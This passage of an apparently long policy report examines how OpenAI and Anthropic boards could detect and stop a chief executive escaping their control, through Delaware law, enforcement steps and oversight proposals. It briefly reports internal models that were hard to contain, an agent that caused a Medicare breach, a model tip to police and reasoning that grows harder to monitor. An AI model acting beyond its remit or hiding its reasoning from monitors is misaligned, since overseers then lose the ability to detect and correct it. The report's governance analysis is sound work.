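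Critics doubt that the committee has enough help. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that the agreement with California requires the foundation to give the committee adequate staff and resources, and claims that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Members of those teams may have kept working on safety, and the critics are looking for faults. But a specialist team is one place a part-time director would expect to find someone who knew what was going on.

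Christiano was appointed to the foundation's board on 9 September, after an outcry over safety and about six weeks before the states' deadline. Because of that timing, the same campaigners dismiss the appointment as closer to public relations than to proactive governance. They may be right about the motive, but what he can do in the post matters more. An alignment researcher who attends company board meetings is better placed than most directors to notice when a technical answer is incomplete.

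Legal investigators may eventually establish when OpenAI's directors were told. California's attorney general is looking into the Hugging Face incident, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The campaigners say documents from the Musk trial have already revealed a pattern of OpenAI deals with companies in which its leaders had personal stakes, including a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held equity. Such evidence is valuable because management cannot easily withhold it, but it comes out months or years after the events.

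### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Overseers have to depend on management or wait for a court unless employees are willing to talk to them. In 2023 the case against Altman rested on what Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati were willing to pass on. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

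The three gave their side the following week in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies, one of them the Safety Advisory Group. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking a story to the press and say they never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each was in a different position:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. He says that internal policies were still being written while the investigation went on and that he tried to follow them as they stood. He told the Associated Press that the company had objected to his manner of communicating with METR.
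- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. By her account she had asked for the access to be removed, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes.

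They also mention rumours about a "shared board-level memo", an allegation that they say nobody ever put to them.

An outsider cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has published its conclusion without the evidence and the researchers naturally describe their own conduct in the best light. A lab has secrets that employees should not share, and the security of its models is also a safety matter. The overseers are better placed to judge, because they could ask to see the investigation and interview the three researchers. This would be a fairly small inquiry and a good test of whether the committee looks into things for itself.

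Whether or not they were justified, the dismissals could slow the flow of information to the board. Balesni was a safety researcher in direct contact with directors, and through that kind of contact the 2023 board could have learned of its problems months earlier. Korbak and the other researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and no longer know what is allowed. An engineer who sees something worrying may wait a few weeks to be sure of the rules before approaching a director, and that delay adds to the board's response time just as a notice period does. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell the overseers and outside evaluators. The researchers ask for clear procedures on working with outside safety organisations, but giving staff an explicit right to speak to the foundation's directors would do more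 for the foundation's oversight.

One encouraging sign is that the three knew whom to write to, could reach the committee directly and expected its members to care. In 2023, the company's staff had no separate safety committee to appeal to. It is not publicly known whether Kolter's committee replied or opened an inquiry.

The letter also contains a technical warning about delays in discovering incidents. Engineers often catch a misbehaving model by reading its written reasoning. The researchers say this is becoming harder with the most advanced models, and Korbak had been investigating why it had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models. If the written reasoning stops reflecting what a model is doing, a review of past runs like the one that uncovered the Medicare breach could take longer or miss the incident.

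### Stronger models that stay inside the labs

The labs' best systems appeared to have moved further out of public view by 24 November. Axios reported that day, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

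OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic's point about internal models is worth remembering for a foundation board. Withholding a dangerous model protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but the people inside the lab still have it, so the gap between what they and everyone else can do keeps growing.

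When a lab releases a model publicly, overseers can learn a great deal about it without having to ask. Within days, independent testers publish scores, customers complain about odd behaviour, security researchers look for weaknesses and rival companies compare the model with their own. A director with no technical staff can read all this and ask awkward questions at the next meeting. When a model stays inside the lab, only employees and invited evaluators produce such evidence, and management decides who they are. Suppliers may see that the lab is using more computing power, but not what for.

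Internal models sometimes leave traces outside the company, as the Medicare agent did, but only if they are connected to the internet. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after discovering the police tip and other unintended actions, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). This precaution is sensible and will probably prevent further break-ins. It also means that the next time a model does something alarming in a test, it will not affect any government agency or police force, so nobody outside the company will have a reason to ask what happened.

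Documents written for investors are a poor substitute. Anthropic's prospectus had to describe the company's risks, and executives face legal penalties for misleading investors. Yet Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thinks it considerably downplays the danger and mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly. Lawyers write such documents to protect a company from lawsuits. A general warning that AI could be dangerous serves that purpose, but a trustee can't learn from it which model was hard to control last month.

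Evaluators who work inside the labs could replace some of the lost evidence. Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators too. The three dismissed researchers fear that OpenAI will use their case as a reason to restrict METR's access. The overseers have as much at stake in whether evaluators could report an alarming finding directly to a director, or would first have to show it to the executives who had let them in.

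## Legal analysis and design proposals: making a decision take effect

Suppose an evaluator has shown a director good evidence that the chief executive is escaping the board's control, and the board votes to act. The decision must then comply with company law, may be challenged in court, and finally has to be carried out by whoever runs the computers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs the legal steps, which can take less than a day if nobody resists.

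### Replacing the directors and the chief executive

Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to elect a director can normally remove that director without cause. Where one class of shares elects particular directors, only that class votes on removing them without cause. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust each hold all of the relevant class, so neither needs another shareholder's vote.

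If a board's members serve staggered terms, however, shareholders can remove directors only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Anthropic's board will become staggered if the founders' special share disappears. Whether the trust could then remove a director who had merely stopped listening to it would depend on the certificate's wording.

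A shareholder with enough votes can usually act by written consent, signing a document and delivering it to the company without a meeting or advance notice. But a company's certificate of incorporation can forbid this, and those of many listed companies do. Shareholders then need a meeting, with at least ten days' notice. In the earlier worked example, that notice alone would use up more than half the time available at a tenfold speed-up. A foundation or trust would want its own shares exempt from any such ban.

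The company board then dismisses the chief executive, normally by simple majority. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent, and a chief executive who sits on the board will not agree to their own removal, so the others must hold a meeting. For a special meeting, a company's bylaws usually require notice to every director, often a day or two ahead. The chief executive would therefore get a warning while still holding the credentials.

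The directors could avoid this by waiting for a regular meeting, though waiting is safe only if the next one is close. In a 2014 case about the software company Allegro Development, Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors need no advance notice of particular items at a regular meeting. Allegro's chief executive sat on the board, and the other directors had agreed privately to replace him and told him only at the meeting.

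The overseers could also remove the chief executive from the company board first, and the remaining directors could then all sign a consent. The OpenAI Foundation can remove Sam Altman from the company board, but he also sits on the foundation's board and would normally receive notice of its special meetings. Anthropic's trust cannot remove Dario Amodei from the company board, because the founders' share controls his seat.

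### If the chief executive goes to court

Delaware's Court of Chancery hears company disputes without a jury. Under section 225 of the state's company law, a shareholder, a director or an officer whose position is in dispute can ask the court to decide who validly holds office. The court treats these cases as urgent and commonly holds a trial within a few weeks to three months of the complaint, depending on how much the two sides disagree about. The loser can appeal.

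Allegro's former chief executive sued seven months after his removal. The court ruled against him about four months later, largely because he had waited so long and had seemed to accept the decision. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling 16 months after the removal. Cyrus Mistry's dispute with Tata took more than three times as long. In both cases the successors ran the business during the dispute, but the danger for an AI lab is that the removed leader would still be running it.

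Temporary orders matter more than the trial because a judge can issue a restraining order within days, or within hours in an emergency. In disputes over who holds office, the court also often issues a "status quo order", which sets out who may run the company until the ruling. It typically lets ordinary business continue but bars unusual steps, such as selling major assets or issuing new shares.

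An AI lab's ordinary business includes training models. If the old chief executive still controlled the systems when the case began, an order in the usual form could leave them in charge of the work the overseers feared. The overseers' lawyers would need to ask for more specific terms, such as a halt to new training runs and a neutral person to hold the main credentials. They would also need evidence clear enough for a judge with no technical background to understand in an afternoon.

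In the worked example, the board needed 27 days without going to court, and a speed-up factor of 2 allowed it 90. If it also had to wait 75 days for a judgment, it would need 102 days and be too late. If it instead obtained a suitable interim order in three days, it would need 30 days and be in time at any factor below 6. These court times are illustrative assumptions, but interim orders do come sooner than judgments.

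A judge can punish disobedience with fines and, eventually, jail. This deters nearly all executives because they expect to remain subject to the law, but a leader who expected to be beyond its reach within a month might disobey anyway. Delaware's court also has no officers to enforce its order at a data centre in another state, where a local court may have to recognise the order before police will act on it.

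### From legal title to the machines

A court can declare who the chief executive is, but other people have to make the systems answer to that person.

| Step | Who normally does it | Does it need management's cooperation? | Who else could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace company directors | Foundation or trust | No | Attorneys general or a court, if the overseers neglect their duty |
| Dismiss the chief executive and appoint a successor | Company board | No, but it needs a willing successor | A court can confirm the result |
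| Take command of staff | Senior managers | Yes | Employees who choose to follow the successor |
| Cancel the old leader's credentials | Security engineers | Yes | Cloud providers, for accounts on their systems |
| Secure the model weights | Security and infrastructure engineers | Yes | Cloud providers; police, if someone has taken a copy |
| Stop or take over running jobs | Engineers who run the computing clusters | Yes | Cloud providers and data-centre operators |

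The overseers can complete the first two steps without management, but each of the others depends on people who were taking the old chief executive's orders that morning. The order of the steps also matters, because nobody can recall a copy of the weights once it has left the building, whereas a cancelled password can be restored. A dismissed leader may also have started many AI agents that hold their own credentials and will keep working after the leader's account is closed.

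Employees could help fastest, because a few of them already have the access that a successor needs. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI suggests that a board shouldn't count on the whole workforce, but a successor can begin with the handful of engineers who administer the most powerful accounts. Overseers should know before a crisis who those engineers are and whether they would obey a valid board resolution. A lawyer could help persuade them by explaining in a letter that a dismissed executive who keeps using the company's systems may be committing a crime.

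Cloud providers own or operate much of the hardware, so they could suspend a lab's accounts even if all its engineers refused to help. But their contracts are with the company, and a provider that received conflicting instructions from the board and the ousted chief executive would probably wait for a court order, since cutting off the wrong side could cost it billions. Amazon and Google also hold shares in Anthropic, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, and may prefer the leader who makes them money. A lab could tell its providers in advance who has the authority to freeze the account in a dispute, which would cost little but is untested.

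Attorneys general can go to court quickly when a charity is involved. Darryll Jones's essay *Enterprise Foundations* describes how the charitable trust that controlled the Hershey chocolate company tried to sell it in 2002. Pennsylvania's attorney general sued, and a judge temporarily blocked the sale about six weeks after the plan became public. The trustees then abandoned the sale. Jones notes that Delaware and California kept authority to make the OpenAI Foundation put public benefit ahead of profit, so they could seek a similar order there. No charity controls Anthropic, so this route is much weaker in its case.

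Six weeks is fast for a public official, but a lab working at ten times the usual pace would do 60 weeks' worth of work in that time. The Hershey case also shows that outside enforcers make mistakes. Economists quoted by Jones estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth and left the trust's beneficiaries, needy children, no better off.

The national government has the most force, but its rules are the least settled. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight in June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing the ceremony for a similar one. The order offers labs a government review before release, and EY notes that several had already agreed in May to give a federal testing centre early access to their models. This review would not cover a model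 that management kept inside the lab. Federal agents could seize a building if the law were being broken, but a board that invited them in might not regain control of the company. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to misuse advanced AI, so a government takeover could shift the risk of misuse from the lab's leaders to the head of state.

### What each proposal would shorten

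Lawyers, campaigners and the labs have proposed many remedies. The table sorts the main ones by which delay in the timing condition each would reduce and by whether anyone has adopted it.

| Measure | Main effect on timing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators inside labs | Faster learning | Anthropic has adopted it voluntarily; proposed as law |
| Direct reporting and whistleblower protection | Faster learning | California law protects some staff; a guaranteed line to overseers is only an idea |
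| Small committee with emergency powers | Faster deliberation and legal steps | OpenAI's safety committee is a partial version; temporary control of systems is untested |
| Limits that halt work until overseers approve | More time for every step | Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that ends automatically; longer waits are proposals; overseers' approval is untested |
| Approval by several people for sensitive uses | Faster enforcement | Anthropic requires two people for access to model weights; giving overseers a share is untested |
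| Models trained to refuse illegitimate seizures of power | Faster enforcement | Anthropic's rules for its general models include it; untested in a real dispute |

### Evaluators and reporting lines

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, whatever other labs did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and desks in the offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

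Evaluators of this kind target the longest delay in the 2026 record. An outsider who can read internal messages and watch a training run may notice within days something a visiting director would never see. Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent and should hold no equity in the company they assess.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that houses some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

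Gyges is right about authority, but underrates what evaluators can do without it. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October was the best public evidence on the pace of any lab, and METR had no power to order anything. Under the agreement behind the assessment, Anthropic could redact confidential material, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. Overseers could build on this by signing the evaluators' contract themselves, so that management could not end the access alone and any attempt to shut the evaluators out would itself be a warning.

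The overseers would also need the unredacted findings. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, that the material could help other developers, does not apply to its own trustees.

Other labs have made looser promises. On 29 September, six companies joined a White House accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Until it does, a company board could ignore the accord without breaking the law.

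Anthropic published its own proposal for binding rules in June. According to The Decoder, it would require labs to issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit would have roughly halved the time OpenAI took to report the breach once it knew, but would not have shortened the weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

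Employees may notice danger sooner than evaluators. Since January 2026, California law has barred large AI developers from punishing employees who are responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors at least once a quarter, excluding any director or officer accused in a report. The exclusion suits complaints about a chief executive, but a warning could still take three months to reach the other directors. Anthropic's trustees are not company directors, so the law does not guarantee that they would see the reports.

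Overseers could close the gap by giving staff a direct line to one named member of the foundation's board or the trust, who must reply within a day. The main objection is that staff would send grudges, misunderstandings and trade secrets along with real warnings, and that the messages would draw part-time overseers into running the company. Someone technically competent who doesn't report to management would have to sort the messages. This would cost a few salaries, which is trivial for a foundation as rich as OpenAI's.

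Faster information helps only if the recipients are willing to act on it. Eldar and Orberg argue that reform should prioritize overseers' independence from investors over their independence from founders or donors. They add that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring seems to have moved it from a non-profit that controls a company to advance a mission towards one that controls a company for income. Overseers who come to see their job as protecting wealth can read an evaluator's warning the day it arrives and still delay acting on it.

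### A small committee with emergency powers

Delaware law lets a company board give a committee most of its own powers, so a lab could set up an emergency committee with an ordinary resolution. A committee of three directors with a quorum of two could meet by telephone within an hour. Its most useful power would be to suspend the chief executive's access and stop new training runs for perhaps ten days while the full board investigated. Suspending access is a smaller step than dismissal and easier to reverse if the warning proves false, so directors might do it on weaker evidence, which is usually all they have at the start.

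A committee would save less time than it appears to, because in the worked example faster deliberation alone did not let the board respond in time. A committee that also received warnings directly might save most of the days that pass before the board learns of the act.

A committee that can act within an hour can also make a mistake that quickly. In 2023 OpenAI's directors removed Altman on mostly second-hand evidence without hearing his side, and a smaller group would have had even fewer people to raise doubts. Worse, someone could use the committee to seize the lab. Two members working with an ambitious executive, or under pressure from a government, could lock everyone else out by claiming there was an emergency.

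Limits on the committee's power would reduce this danger. The committee could be allowed to stop work but not to start it, so that capturing the committee would not give anyone the use of the models. Each freeze could expire unless the full board renewed it, and the committee could be required to tell the overseers and an outside evaluator at once. A plotter might still gain from a freeze that locked out the lab's honest staff, so the engineers carrying it out would need to cut off everyone's access to the most dangerous systems, including that of the committee's allies. No lab is known to have tried a rule like this.

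### Limits set in advance

Every measure so far speeds up the overseers, whereas a limit agreed in advance slows down management. If a model may not be used for certain work until a fixed period has passed or the overseers have approved, management can't start that work immediately while the overseers are still deciding.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 30 November that American law include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He also listed risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment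 and may lengthen it.

In the timing condition, a wait adds to *F*, the calendar days that AI cannot shorten. At a factor of 10, the board in the worked example had 18 days and needed 27. If the leaders had to train one more frontier model and then wait 14 days before using it for research, the board would have 32 days, which is enough. A 60-to-90-day wait would give it 78 to 108 days. So even Anthropic's short wait could give a board enough time in a close case.

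The 14-day rule is voluntary, so it would help against haste but do little to stop a leader who already intends to escape control. It also applies only to research that improves future models, so management could still use a new model on its first day to find weaknesses in other people's systems or to replace staff.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström supposes, waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly a year to a year and a half. Häggström would rather stop altogether. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also considers Anthropic's standards far too low, though he agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter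 laws and that obeying a safety law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in a single step when it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". Such limits are fragile when labs are that close. A lab can lose a large part of its lead with each month it waits, so every limit creates pressure to shorten it.

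Anthropic has already given way to that pressure once. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangers. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. The argument has some merit, but it will be at least as strong in any future race, including one in which pausing matters far more. Earlier versions of the policy let the company board approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could object but not veto.

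OpenAI expects its operating principles to change and promises to be transparent about when, how and why. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the idea as an agreement among labs, with safeguards required before each step up in capability. Such an agreement would be a stronger check if someone other than management decided when the safeguards were good enough.

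A limit is harder to rewrite if any change requires the overseers' consent, as changes to OpenAI's mission already do under the terms of the OpenAI Foundation's shares. A lab could also require the overseers' approval for training above a certain amount of computing power, or before a new model could do research unsupervised. Work would stop unless they approved it, so a slow decision would delay the company but do little harm to the public. Overseers would come under constant pressure to approve, and after twenty routine approvals the next might be a formality. Because a leader who wanted to break the limit would not ask for permission, they would also need independent measurements of computing use.

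Legislation would be harder still for a lab to change by itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that AI moves at "a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly". Congress might take years to pass a speed limit, so for now overseers have to rely on rules the labs wrote for themselves.

### Shared approval and models that refuse

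The remaining proposals would make it harder for a leader to use the systems alone. Banks have long required two employees to open a vault, and Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its model weights. A lab could extend this rule to other sensitive acts, such as removing a model's safeguards, changing whose instructions it follows or moving the weights elsewhere. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says developers should protect their systems against threats from inside the company as well as outside. Forethought asks for security that holds even against senior executives.

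That last condition is the hardest to meet. If both approvers report to the chief executive, who can dismiss them, requiring a second approval may add little protection. At least one approver should answer to the overseers, and management should not be able to replace that person. This could cut enforcement from days to minutes, because the leader would never have had complete control to hand over. But the approvers would become targets for hackers and blackmailers, and in a real cyberattack the lab might need to act while the second approver was asleep. A sensible design would require extra approval only for a few rare acts, and would let any one person stop a job.

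Training AI models to refuse some orders would restore a check that is lost when they replace human employees. Forethought recommends that AI systems obey the law, and that systems doing AI research refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert hidden loyalties. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 forbids Claude to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If this held in practice, copies of Claude that had replaced a company's engineers would still refuse the chief executive's worst orders.

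Claude's constitution covers models for general use, but a lab can train specialised ones to different rules. A leader with enough access could also retrain a model to comply. Even an honest model might not know whom to obey. In a disputed dismissal, each side would present documents to show that it was the lawful authority, and a model that guessed wrong could lock the overseers out. Models could refuse large, irreversible acts requested by either side until a court or an agreed procedure had settled the dispute. Nobody has shown that this would work under pressure, and many people would dislike software deciding who had a legitimate claim to run a company.

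Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. But it argues that some, such as government oversight, are outside any one leader's control, and that the rest become harder to remove once staff understand why they exist. Engineers ordered to remove a well-known safeguard would also realize that something was wrong.

### Deterrence

A power of removal may work mainly as a deterrent. A chief executive who believes that the overseers would learn of a dangerous act within days, and could enforce a dismissal, has good reason not to attempt one. Forethought makes a related point, that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. If deterrence works, there would be no removals to record, so the absence of removals wouldn't show whether a board was effective or inattentive.

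The threat of dismissal is a weaker deterrent if a chief executive expects the dismissal to fail, and executives learned in 2023 that one can fail within days. Near the end of a race, the threat could even do harm, because a leader who was close to a decisive advantage and expected to be dismissed next week might hurry to finish first. The threat is therefore most useful early, while the leader still needs other people and has a career to lose.

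Overseers could make the threat more believable by rehearsing it. Twice a year, a lab could practise transferring control of its main credentials, computing clusters and cloud accounts to a stand-in chief executive, with an evaluator timing each step. The timings would replace the worked example's guess of five days for practical enforcement with a measurement. If the engineers could not complete the transfer, the overseers would find out while the chief executive was still cooperating. However, management would also learn how the overseers planned to act, and a hostile leader could prepare for it.
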